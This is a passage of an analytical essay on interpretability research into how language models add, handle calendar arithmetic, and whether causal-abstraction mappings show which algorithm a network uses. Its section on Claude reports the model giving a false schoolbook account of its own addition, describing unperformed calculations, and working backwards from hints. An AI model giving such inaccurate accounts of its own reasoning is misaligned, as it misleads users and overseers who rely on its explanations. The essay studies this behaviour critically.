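Nikankin and colleagues first copied activations from a run on one question into a run on another to see which parts of the model affected the answer. In Llama3-8B, a few attention components copy the two numbers and the operation sign to the last position in the text, and hidden layers in the second half of the model turn them into an answer. They then tested the hidden units, or neurons, one at a time. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to answer correctly.

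Many neurons showed simple patterns when their activation was plotted against the two numbers in the question. One neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, when the answer has a particular last digit, or when the two numbers are equal. A program assigned a rule to a neuron if the rule covered at least 60% of the questions that activated the neuron most. It found a rule for 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. Several of these rules apply to 226 − 68. Each adds a little to the score of 158, and together they put it ahead of every other number.

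Two ablation experiments support this account. In the first, the researchers switched off every neuron that followed a given rule. Accuracy on the questions that rule covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and accuracy on other questions fell less. In the second, they used each question's numbers and correct answer to predict which rules should apply, then switched off neurons that follow those rules. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of the predicted neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

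Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor a memorised list of answers. They argue that a real algorithm should work everywhere, whereas Llama3-8B got 97% of the additions and 84% of the multiplications right. This is weak evidence, since people who use the schoolbook method make mistakes too. The ablations are also less decisive than they look. In the pizza networks, each hidden unit responds to some directions on the circle more than others, so removing the units that matter most for one sum would also hurt that sum more than the rest, even though those networks carry out a general method.

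### A spiral in the same models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, claim to have found such a method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The internal state for a number a is roughly a combination of nine quantities: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. These give the number a position on a line and on four circles, which together make a kind of spiral. The position on the circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the position on the one with period 2 shows whether the number is even.

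They tested this by running GPT-J on one sum and replacing its state for the first number with a state rebuilt from the nine quantities for a different number. At the best layer, this raised the model's score for the new sum by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 for copying that number's whole state and 6.13 for using nine quantities chosen by a standard statistical method. When GPT-J adds, attention copies both numbers' spirals to the last position, layers 14 to 18 build the spiral for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

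Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that turns two positions into the position of the sum. They suppose it uses the trigonometric identities from the previous section. The two accounts conflict at this step. On Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, GPT-J has a general operation that combines any two positions, while on Nikankin and colleagues' account it has only a large collection of separate responses to patterns.

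Much of the rest is compatible. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be reading from the circle with period 10, and one that responds to a range of sums could be reading from the line and the slowest circle. This resembles the approximate remainder method that McCracken and colleagues found in modular networks. Researchers could test the disputed step by putting the model in a state halfway between those for 36 and 37, which no number in the experiment produces. A trigonometric operation should then give a state halfway between two sums, but a collection of memorised responses might not.

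Each account may also be right for different models and operations. The spiral for the sum explains less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock may be one method among several. In GPT-J, the spiral did worse than the statistical method on whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. The trigonometric account therefore looks strongest for addition in GPT-J, while the collection-of-rules account looks more plausible for division.

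### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a sum in which the partial rules are few enough to follow. The researchers traced the features, or recognisable patterns of activity, that lead Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer 95 when it adds 36 and 59. Two paths run in parallel:

1. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
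2. The other path fixes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5, much as a person recalls that 6 + 9 is 15.
3. The two results combine. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

An intervention supports the second path. Claude uses the same features to predict that volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. However, Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may introduce artefacts.

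Neither path can give the answer alone, but an exact version of the method shows that two such rules can be enough together. It rounds each number to the nearest five, adds the rounded numbers, and chooses the number closest to that total that has the right last digit. For 34 + 54, the rounded total is 35 + 55 = 90 and the last digit is 8, so the answer is 88. Rounding to the nearest five changes a whole number by at most 2, so the rounded total is off by at most 4. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so every wrong candidate is at least 6 away from the rounded total, and the right answer is always the closest.

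This method doesn't require carrying. For numbers from 0 to 99, it could use a table of 441 rounded sums and a table of 100 last digits instead of a list of 10,000 answers. But it works only if the estimate is close enough. Rounding to the nearest ten would turn 34 + 54 into 30 + 50, which gives an estimate of 80. The closest number to 80 that ends in 8 is 78, but the correct sum is 88.

Most of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers are off by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Failing to carry does not seem to explain these errors, because answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace the errors to the last stage, where numbers 10 away from the right answer also get high scores. An estimate of size is evidently not precise enough without the circles. When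 they added positions on a line that fitted GPT-J's number states almost perfectly, they got sums up to 100 right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

### A false account of the method

When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But the traced features show a different process. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic in a single step.

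Claude's false account of its method shows that it doesn't know how it adds, but it could still know that 36 + 59 = 95. Goldman's newspaper reader did not know what had happened because the reader's belief depended on a mistake about one link in the chain. Claude gave its answer before anyone asked for an explanation, so the answer did not depend on the false account. People also recognise faces without being able to say accurately how they do it, and nobody concludes that they don't know who their friends are.

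A user who follows the steps in Claude's explanation has a sound argument that the sum is 95, even though Claude did not use that argument. But if the user accepts the answer only because they believe Claude carried the 1, they are relying on something false, as Goldman's newspaper reader does.

A plausible explanation is also no evidence that the model used a correct method. When the researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation they found no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint. If such an answer is right, it is right by luck, even though the explanation may look as good as the one for 36 + 59. But when a model writes out its working before it answers, each step can influence the next. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the steps and see whether the answer changes.

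### The same sum in symbols, words and code

A method that works only for sums written in symbols would answer only a very narrow range of questions correctly. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, therefore gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. The form greatly affected accuracy. Llama-3-8B got 75.4% of the multiplications right in symbols, 96.9% in code and 65.3% in word problems.

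They identified the most important neurons separately for each form and kept those that appeared on all three lists. Then they found calculations that Llama-3-8B got right in one form and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most of the errors, while copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They also checked whether each shared neuron followed the same families of rules in all three forms.

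| Operation | Failures in symbols that copying repaired | Shared neurons with the same rule families in all three forms |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | more than 97% | 53.9% |
| Subtraction | more than 97% | 23.5% |
| Multiplication | 80% to 85% | 20.1% |
| Division | about 90% from word problems, less consistent from code | 24.8% |

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the three forms use largely the same machinery, and that the model fails when the form of a question puts this machinery in the wrong state. The repairs show that the shared neurons carry what the model needs to produce the right answer. They show less about how it works out the answer, because late neurons may already contain the result, in which case copying them amounts to copying the answer. The same problem arose with the ten numbers in the modular network. The figures for the rules are more informative about how the model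 calculates. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same rule families in every form, although the overlap was well above chance.

This work somewhat changes the picture from 2024, because a collection of tricks for one type of question would be unlikely to reappear in word problems and code. The research company Goodfire reports that Llama 3.1 8B reuses its addition mechanism even for calculations about months. But the 2026 studies still mostly examine models from 2024 or earlier answering in one step. They don't show how well today's models add, or how a model uses these rules when it writes out its reasoning before answering.

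### Whether partial rules can make a correct algorithm

There is a good case against counting such a combination of partial rules as an algorithm. Any list of answers is also a collection of rules, each covering one question, so if every collection counted, the implementation condition would again require only right answers. We should also have some reason to expect an algorithm to work on questions nobody has checked. With thousands of overlapping rules, many of which fail to apply in cases they should cover, it may be impossible to find a reason shorter than a list of results.

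However, unreliable individual rules do not count against the combination. In the modular networks, each frequency also gives high scores to some wrong answers, which other frequencies rule out. It would be inconsistent to accept those networks and reject a language model merely because its rules are partial.

What matters is whether the rules always favour the right answer when they are added up. Write S(c) for the total score that they give to a candidate answer c to the question a + b. The combination is correct over a range if, for all a and b in that range,

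S(a + b) > S(c) for every c other than a + b.

A short proof shows that the method of rounding to the nearest five satisfies a condition of this sort. For a real model, the inequality will often fail somewhere. On average, more neurons applied to the questions Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected mistakes where too few rules applied. The neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer on the questions it got wrong, which suggests that the scores caused the mistakes.

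To show that a language model's addition meets the implementation condition, researchers would have to fix the range and form of the questions, show that the inequality holds throughout that range, and show by intervention that the model's answers result from the rules. For example, they could copy the estimate from a run on 20 + 32 into a run on 36 + 59 and leave the last digit unchanged. If the account of Claude is right, the answer should become 55, the closest number to 52 that ends in 5. There would be no reason to expect this if the model had memorised a list of sums. No study described here has done all three for a language model.

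The range needs care because accuracy can fall sharply outside it. GPT-J got 80.5% of additions right when the numbers went up to 99 and the prompt told it to output only a number. It got 23% right when the numbers went up to 300 and the prompt had no instruction. The difference in prompts means the range may not explain the whole drop, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently. The number of terms matters too. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, found that GPT-NeoX-20B, a model from 2022, was good at sums with two numbers but got at most 12% right with three, as in 75 + 16 − 48.

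A range fixed in advance can still have a limit set by how the method works. A method whose tables stop at 100 can be correct up to 100, and a rough estimate can be good enough until its error reaches 5. Within such a range, an answer is not lucky just because the model would fail outside it.

The pattern of errors helps to show which right answers are lucky. Llama3.1-8B got 98% of the 10,000 sums of two numbers up to 99 right, so it does not strictly meet the condition for that range. If the errors are occasional slips in a method that otherwise scores the right answer well above the alternatives, its other answers can still be knowledge. If the right answer often scores only slightly higher than the alternatives, for no discernible reason, many of the correct answers are lucky. When GPT-J is wrong by exactly 10, it has the last digit right, so it may meet the condition for the question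 "What is the last digit?" without meeting it for "What is the sum?"

Accuracy alone can hide the difference. GPT-J scored 64% on division and Pythia-6.9B scored 75%, far above their scores on the other operations. But the division questions required whole-number answers, and about half of those answers were 0, so a program that always answered 0 would have scored about 50%.

Stable internal states are not enough either, since the machine that is stuck on "valid" would be perfectly stable. *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's internal state for a question shifts when the wording, format, context or language changes. Qwen2.5-7B was tested on altered versions of factual and mathematical questions that it had answered correctly in their original form. It was right 83.8% of the time when its state had been stable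 and 66.3% when it had not. Stability is therefore a useful sign that an answer would stay correct if the question were reworded. But Gemma-3-1B had more stable states for mathematics than Qwen2.5-32B, even though it got only 2% of the mathematical questions right and Qwen2.5-32B got 76%.

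## A language model that works out "six months after August"

August is the eighth month, so six months after August is month 14, which is February of the next year. This is addition modulo 12. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14, much as it would for any other sum, and then turns 14 into February. It doesn't get the answer by moving round a circle of months, even though language models have the months laid out in a circle in their internal states and the small networks that learned modular addition do it on a circle.

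### Why the circle looked like the mechanism

The guess had some experimental support. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports experiments that altered the internal state of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B at the word for the month or weekday. The experiments moved the state's position on the circle to that of another month or day and replaced the rest of that state with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole state from another question. The model therefore uses the circle to identify the month in the question. But a model that read "August" off the circle, converted it to 8 and then added would respond in the same way.

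Llama's errors fit the guess badly. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama about months, weekdays and 24-hour times, using every starting point and every offset up to two full cycles. The last two columns of the table below cover all these questions, with weeks starting on Monday.

| Task | Accuracy for offsets up to one cycle | Answer falls within the first cycle | Answer falls after the cycle restarts |
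|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 100% | 61% |

A circle has no beginning, so a model that moved around it should answer "four months after November" as accurately as "four months after January". But Llama was much worse at questions that ran past December.

The circle is also missing where the calculation takes place. Llama has 32 layers, each with an attention step followed by a block of hidden units. The starting month and the offset come together in layer 18, at the last position in the prompt, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that position until layers 22 to 25.

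By then, the circle does affect what the model outputs. When Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved Llama's state along the weekday circle at layer 28, its answers changed smoothly from one day to the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tried the same at layer 2 and found that the effects came in steps. Points between two days did not seem to represent anything. For example, moving the state for Wednesday partway towards Thursday barely changed the model's predicted departure time for a train. So the circle at layer 2 looks more like seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring.

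### Moving a sum from one question to another

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, the trained rotation that finds an alignment map, to locate the starting point, the offset and the answer in Llama's internal state. They report that the two inputs could be changed separately with over 95% interchange-intervention accuracy just before the layer-18 block. The individual figures for the calendar tasks run from 93% to 99%. Just after the block, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and the answer was now there to copy. The block therefore does much of the work of combining the inputs. (For plain sums, the accuracy before the block was only 62% to 64%, so the two numbers were already partly mixed.)

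This result is consistent with both moving round a circle and adding, since both would combine the inputs. The researchers therefore copied results between calendar questions and plain sums. If Llama uses ordinary addition for both, copying the result of 6 + 8 into any month question should produce "February". Copying in this direction worked about as often as Llama answers month questions correctly without interference, and at least 40% of the time for each calendar task. In the other direction, copying the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum should produce 14. Over 60% of the results copied from month questions produced the predicted number, counting some that were exactly 100 too high, and none produced a month.

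Some of these transplants test whether the model moves around a circle of months or adds numbers. Two months after January and three months after December are both March, but the sums are 3 (1 + 2) and 15 (12 + 3). On a circle of 12 months, both calculations would end at the same point, and the model could not recover the difference. But the transplants produced 3 in one case and 15 in the other.

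The shape of the representations suggested an algorithm that the model doesn't use, and interventions corrected the mistake. Both algorithms give the right answer if a model carries them out fully, but they can go wrong in different places. Only the two-step method has a separate step for converting 14 into February, and that step can fail even when the addition succeeds.

### Twenty-eight neurons

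Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer-18 block, that write mainly to the part of the state that holds the sum. Switching them off lowered accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, and on months from 81% to 37%. Switching off all the other neurons in the block instead left accuracy at 86% on addition and 78% on months.

The neurons fall into groups whose activity repeats as the sum increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group works out where the sum lies on a circle of its own. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* goes through 6 + 8:

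1. On the circle with period 2, both numbers are at 0, so the sum is at 0 and must be even.
2. On the circle with period 5, 6 is at 1 and 8 is at 3, so the sum is at 4.
3. On the circle with period 10, the sum is at 4, so it could be 4, 14, 24 and so on.
4. The slower circles distinguish 14 from the other candidates.

As in the modular networks, the faster circles help separate neighbouring numbers. When the researchers switched off only the two neurons with period 2, probability shifted from the right month to its neighbours.

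These neurons also help with the dispute over how language models add, because they fit parts of the accounts given by Kantamneni and Tegmark and by Nikankin and colleagues. In one of the neurons, one input responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and another responds when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 5. The neuron multiplies the two inputs, and the trigonometric method needs this kind of multiplication. By itself the neuron looks like it follows a partial rule, but the outputs of all the period-5 neurons add up, like arrows laid end to end, to an arrow that points roughly to the sum's place on the circle.

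### Results that fit less well

Copying the result of "six months after August" into a plain sum raises the probability of 114 as well as 14, and 114 is occasionally the most likely answer. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama never needs to represent the hundreds when it works with calendars, because the sums are always small. If so, the copied state represents a number ending in 14 rather than 14 itself, and the new prompt has to determine the hundreds.

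The weekday results are harder to interpret. Sums copied from weekday questions come out 4 too high, as if Monday were day 5. In another experiment, the results were most consistent when Saturday counted as 0, which would make Monday day 2. Feucht and colleagues admit that this is messy and do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days. This weakens the evidence for addition in the weekday task, because choosing a numbering to fit the results makes it easier for the hypothesis to match them.

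Llama also relies mainly on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 for the weekday task, and these cannot distinguish 4 from 14. If Monday is 1, a sum of 4 means Thursday and a sum of 14 means Sunday. A method with no other information could get at most 68 of the 98 weekday questions right. Llama got 70, so it must have had some information about the tens digit, but perhaps not much.

The experiment with Saturday as 0 was a test of steering. Feucht and colleagues located the circles using only plain sums, then set positions on them directly while Llama answered calendar questions. On average, the answers moved to the intended month or day, but the researchers had to make the signals ten times their natural strength. The results also varied between questions, with steering working well for "seven months after January" and largely failing for "three months after January". Goodfire calls its account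 "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. A signal ten times its normal size may put the model in a state that no question would produce, as forcing both units of a pair above zero did in the pairs network. The transplants are better evidence because they copy values from actual runs.

Llama did poorly when asked explicitly for (a + b) mod 12, and worse than on the calendar questions even when the numbers were just as small. It therefore doesn't seem to have a general method for modular addition that it applies to calendars. It has a method for ordinary addition and some way of turning the results into months that Feucht and colleagues did not analyse.

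### A right sum behind a wrong month

Twenty months after October is June, since 10 + 20 = 30, which is 6 more than the 24 months in two years. Llama gets this question wrong. Yet when Feucht and colleagues transplanted its internal result into a plain addition problem, the model could output 30. Across the month questions that Llama answered wrongly, 63% of the transplants gave the correct sum.

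That is close to the rate for month questions in general, so Llama seems to add about as well when its final answer is wrong as it does overall. The remaining 37% are not clear evidence of bad addition, because transplants sometimes fail even when the original answer was right. Most of the errors probably occur when Llama converts the sum into a month. It was right about every month question with a sum up to 12, about 68% of those with sums from 13 to 24, and about 31% of those with larger sums.

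When Llama gets the sum right and the month wrong, it does not know the month, because its answer is false. There is a better case that it knows the sum, because the internal result is true, it comes from a method that gets 97% of plain sums right, and later layers use it. A teacher who found the correct sum in the margin next to a wrong month would give the pupil credit for the addition.

But the pupil can read the 30 in the margin and use it for something else. Llama's 30 lasts for one run, and only the later layers can use it. Researchers had to move it into another question to get the model to output it. Knowledge requires belief, and many philosophers would hesitate to call such a state a belief.

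We can mostly avoid this difficulty by asking Llama for 10 + 20 directly. If it answers 30 by the same mechanism, it has as good a claim to know that 10 + 20 = 30 as to know any other sum. The wrong month does not count against that claim, because the error occurs in a different step. The transplant also shows that Llama used the correct sum in the calendar question, although it still gave the wrong month.

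The evidence is weaker when researchers can only read a correct answer from a model's internal state. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that small trained classifiers could recover correct results even when the model output something else. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a classifier reading the internal state of Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous medical cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, while the model's text identified only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper calls this a gap between what the model knows and what it does. But a classifier can find information that the model never uses. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), internal states carried some information about whether an answer was correct, and removing it changed only 1.5% of the answers. The evidence for Llama's sums meets a stricter test, because copying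 one into another question changes the answer predictably.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model like the machine stuck on "valid". The model answered "yes" every time it was asked whether a conclusion followed from some premises, and was right exactly half the time. But its score for "yes" exceeded its score for "no" by more when the conclusion did follow. Raising the margin required for a "yes" brought accuracy to 81%. The model had most of what it needed to judge the arguments, but its "yes" to a valid one was still lucky, because it would have given the same answer to an invalid one.

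### Whether a shared mechanism is a reason for trust

Queloz and Beckmann use Llama's addition mechanism as an example of internal organisation that justifies trusting a model on new questions. Llama uses the same neurons for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. They argue that as long as these neurons remain active and control the output, we can expect Llama to handle unseen examples of all these kinds. This is partly right, because when tasks share a mechanism, success at one is evidence about the others, which it would not be if Llama had memorised a separate list of answers for each task.

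However, the questions that run past December show that this support is limited. The shared mechanism is active on these questions and often produces the right sum, which influences the answer, but Llama still gets 45% of them wrong. A later step can convert the sum incorrectly, even if no competing mechanism overrides it.

Queloz and Beckmann could fairly reply that they require sound circuitry for the whole task, which here includes the conversion. But the shared mechanism then gives us much more reason to trust the sum than the month. Each new kind of question may need its own steps before and after the addition, and success on other kinds is no evidence that those steps work.

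The model's accuracy fell from 81% to 19% when Feucht and colleagues reworded the question to ask in which month a pregnant woman would give birth, given the current month and the number of months to go. Switching off the 28 neurons lowered it further, to 13%, so the mechanism was still contributing to the answers.

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested this kind of inference in 13 models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the models additions and subtractions in numerals and then in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for numerals, 36.4% for English and 6.8% for Italian. For each model, they identified the 1% of units that contributed most to its answers in numerals, and measured how much each answer in words relied on them. When an answer hardly relied on these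 units, it was almost always wrong. When it relied on them heavily, it was more likely to be right, but still far from certain. The absence of the shared mechanism is therefore a strong reason for distrust, while its presence is only a modest reason for trust.

De Varda and colleagues measured which units the models used but did not establish what those units computed. Overlap in units can be misleading. In Llama-3.2-3B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found 17 components that six different tasks all relied on, but 14 of them were whole blocks of hidden units, which may serve many unrelated purposes. Feucht and colleagues have much better evidence of a shared method, because sums work when moved between tasks and individual neurons respond to the same patterns in each. But a model might not use that method on a new question, because *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability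 of Language Models* (2026) found that models can rely on different mechanisms even for variants of a single task.

Llama does not meet the implementation condition for month questions with offsets up to two years, because it gets about a third of them wrong. The case that it meets the condition is stronger for questions whose answers fall in the same calendar year. Llama got all 66 of these right, and their arithmetic also sets them apart, because the sum is already the number of the right month and the model never has to subtract 12. "Six months after August" is outside this range. It belongs with the questions that have offsets of at most a year and answers after December, and Llama gets only about two-thirds of those right. Llama reaches "February" from a correct sum, but whether the answer is right by luck depends on how Llama turns 14 into a month.

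## Random networks that can be matched to any algorithm

The evidence that Llama adds 6 and 8 to get from August to February depends on a rotation, which picks out the part of its internal state that holds the sum. But the definition of causal abstraction also permits alignment maps far more complicated than rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if maps can be arbitrarily complicated, a network that gives the right answers will match practically any algorithm that gives the same answers. In their experiments, complicated maps even matched an algorithm to networks with random weights that couldn't do the task. If matches are this easy to find, matching a correct algorithm is no evidence of how a network reached its answer.

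### What the theorem assumes

Like the rotations in distributed alignment search, the maps in the theorem give each layer's activations new coordinates and reserve some of these for each variable of the algorithm, but they can do so in any way that is reversible. The theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as sentences can.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
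3. At every layer and for every possible answer, some activations would make the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that even transformers with random starting weights almost certainly meet the second assumption, if we treat their activations as exact numbers. However, the hand-built pairs network does not meet it, because the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0 both set its first hidden layer to zeros. That layer no longer contains the first item, so no map could match it to an algorithm that stores the first item for later.

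The fifth assumption limits what "any algorithm" means. If a network adds correctly, we could match it to the schoolbook method or to counting up one at a time, but not to an algorithm for multiplication.

### How to build a map that always works

Suppose a network has memorised the sums of three numbers. One of its layers holds an arbitrary code for the question, such as 17 for 1 + 3 + 5 and 88 for 4 + 5 + 6, and later layers look up the answer. It never adds the first two numbers. A version of Sutter and colleagues' construction makes it look as if it does:

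1. Redescribe the layer with two coordinates, each of which repeats the whole code. The state for 1 + 3 + 5 becomes (17, 17), and the state for 4 + 5 + 6 becomes (88, 88).
2. Let the first coordinate stand for the partial sum. To read it, find the question with that code and add its first two numbers. So 17 means 4, and 88 means 9.
3. Copy the first coordinate from the run on 4 + 5 + 6 into the run on 1 + 3 + 5. The result is (88, 17).
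4. No question produces two different codes, so we are free to decide which activations (88, 17) stands for. The algorithm predicts 9 + 5 = 14, so choose unused activations that make the later layers output 14.
5. Do the same for every other pair of different codes.

Every interchange intervention now gives the predicted output. The map has infinitely many suitable activations to choose from, because activations that lead to 14 still lead to 14 after a small enough change. For algorithms with several steps, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

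The problem is that whoever builds the map has to work out 9 + 5 themselves to decide what (88, 17) stands for, and the network only looks up the result.

### Networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues trained small reversible networks as alignment maps to see whether such maps can be found in practice. They first tested a network that had learned the pairs task. Rotations matched its third layer to the three-gate algorithm much less well than its earlier layers, which suggested that the earlier layers held the comparisons in an accessible form. The more complicated maps matched all three layers almost perfectly. On networks with random weights, the most complicated map still reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of over 80%, where chance is about 50%.

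Sutter and colleagues also used a language task. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one internal variable records whether the giver was named first or second, and the algorithm outputs the other name. They tested Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million weights, and only the two largest learned the task. Complicated maps reached 100% accuracy on models of every size before training, when the models' weights were still random. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but one of the maps scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training started.

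This is consistent with the fifth assumption, that the network can do the task, because the theorem and the experiments use different standards. Geiger, Harding and Icard also list success at the task among the theorem's assumptions. The theorem concerns a perfect match, which has to hold even when nobody intervenes. Without intervention, a random model often gives the wrong name, so it does not match the algorithm perfectly, as Sutter and colleagues accept. The experiments measure interchange-intervention accuracy, which mostly depends on swaps between different inputs.

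The construction shows how a network that gives wrong answers can pass those swaps. Suppose the memorising network wrongly answers 50 to 1 + 3 + 5. Step 4 works as before, and every swap between different questions still gives the predicted output. The error would appear only if someone copied a run into itself, which rarely happens when a program picks the pairs at random. Researchers should therefore report a network's ordinary accuracy whenever they report its interchange-intervention accuracy.

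### Rocks and walls that run programs

Philosophers faced a similar problem decades before this theorem. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object runs every program of a simple kind. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B and A, one per minute. A rock is never in exactly the same condition twice, so we can use "A" for its condition in the first or third minute and "B" for its condition in the second. The rock has then gone through A, B and A. John Searle argued in 1992 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

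David Chalmers replied that these descriptions cover only what actually happened. A program also determines what would have happened from a different state or with a different input, and nothing about the rock corresponds to that. He also required that a program's state have several components, that each be realised by its own part of the object, and that these parts affect one another as the components do. Causal abstraction is a more exact version of this idea.

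Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the new theorem is a stronger argument than Putnam's or Searle's, because its maps also give the right answers to what-if questions. Taken literally, Chalmers's demand for separate parts would exclude these maps, since each coordinate depends on a whole layer, but it would also exclude good matches. In the network that learned the pairs task, for example, the search found the comparisons only after rotating the whole layer.

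For programs with inputs and outputs, Putnam's conclusion was closer to the new theorem. He argued that any system with the right outputs would count as running the program, so claims about its inner organisation would reduce to claims about its behaviour. Similarly, the implementation condition would require only right answers if any map between algorithm and network were allowed. We avoided this for modular addition by requiring intermediate steps to correspond to internal states, but an unrestricted map can supply those correspondences too. A network that had memorised every sum would then count as using the schoolbook method.

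The machine stuck on "valid" would still fail, because it gives wrong answers about invalid sentences. But a system that was right about every question by pure luck could pass. Relying on interchange-intervention accuracy alone would be even worse, because if a random Pythia model happened to output "Juana", we would credit it with a correct algorithm even though its answer was pure luck.

Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that these networks implement the algorithms in a minimal sense. The map gives perfect control over the network, at least in principle, but they think it lacks explanatory value. This is a reasonable view of what "implement" means, but knowledge requires more than the possibility of control. The memorising network's answer to 1 + 3 + 5 comes from a lookup, whatever an outsider could make the network do with a sufficiently elaborate map. The answer therefore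 fails the third clause of the condition, which requires it to result from adding 1 and 3 first.

### When the questions are too limited

Even simple maps can mislead if researchers test them on too few questions. In 1982, Saul Kripke described an operation he called quus, which gives the same result as plus if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only added numbers below 57, their past answers fit both operations. Kripke asked what makes it true that this person meant plus all along, so that their answer to 68 + 57 should be 125 and not 5.

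Part of this puzzle is easier for networks, because the weights already determine what a network will output for 68 + 57, and anyone can run it to find out. Kripke thought that machines do not escape the puzzle, because they can break down and nothing in their physical construction determines which outputs count as breakdowns. The implementation condition can be applied without settling this, because it fixes the kind of question in advance and requires the right answers. If a network is supposed to add any two numbers up to 99, an output of 5 for 68 + 57 is wrong whatever the network was "really" computing. However, testing an alignment map only on numbers below 57 would not reveal this error.

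Limited inputs can also make the wrong part of a network look like the cause of its answers. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. A hidden unit h copies x₁, the output copies h, and nothing uses x₂. If the only inputs that occur are (0, 0) and (1, 1), someone might propose an algorithm that reads x₂, stores it in h and outputs it.

This algorithm passes every test on those inputs. For example, if we set h to 1 during a run on (0, 0), the algorithm predicts 1 and the network outputs 1. The input (1, 0) would expose the mistake, because the algorithm predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

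Banning complicated maps would not help, because this map just pairs each variable with a single unit. If we added the condition that x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the predictions would be correct, but the explanation would still be wrong about the cause. To find the right cause, researchers have to try an input such as (1, 0) or check which weights lead into h.

### Allowing only rotations

The most common way to avoid the theorem is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. The construction in the proof then fails, because it has to choose separately what each mixed state, such as (88, 17), stands for, and a linear map fixes them all at once. The experiments also give this restriction some support. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy during training, while the complicated maps scored well throughout.

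Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them to believe the model stores the variable linearly, but that they cannot justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the maps may have learned part of the task too.

One reason to prefer linear maps is that each unit adds up weighted activations, so it can easily use information that an earlier layer stores along a particular direction. But networks don't have to store everything this way. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Róbert Csordás and colleagues on small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored each symbol's identity as the direction of a signal and its position as the signal's size. If we allowed only rotations, we would have to deny that such networks carry out the method they actually use.

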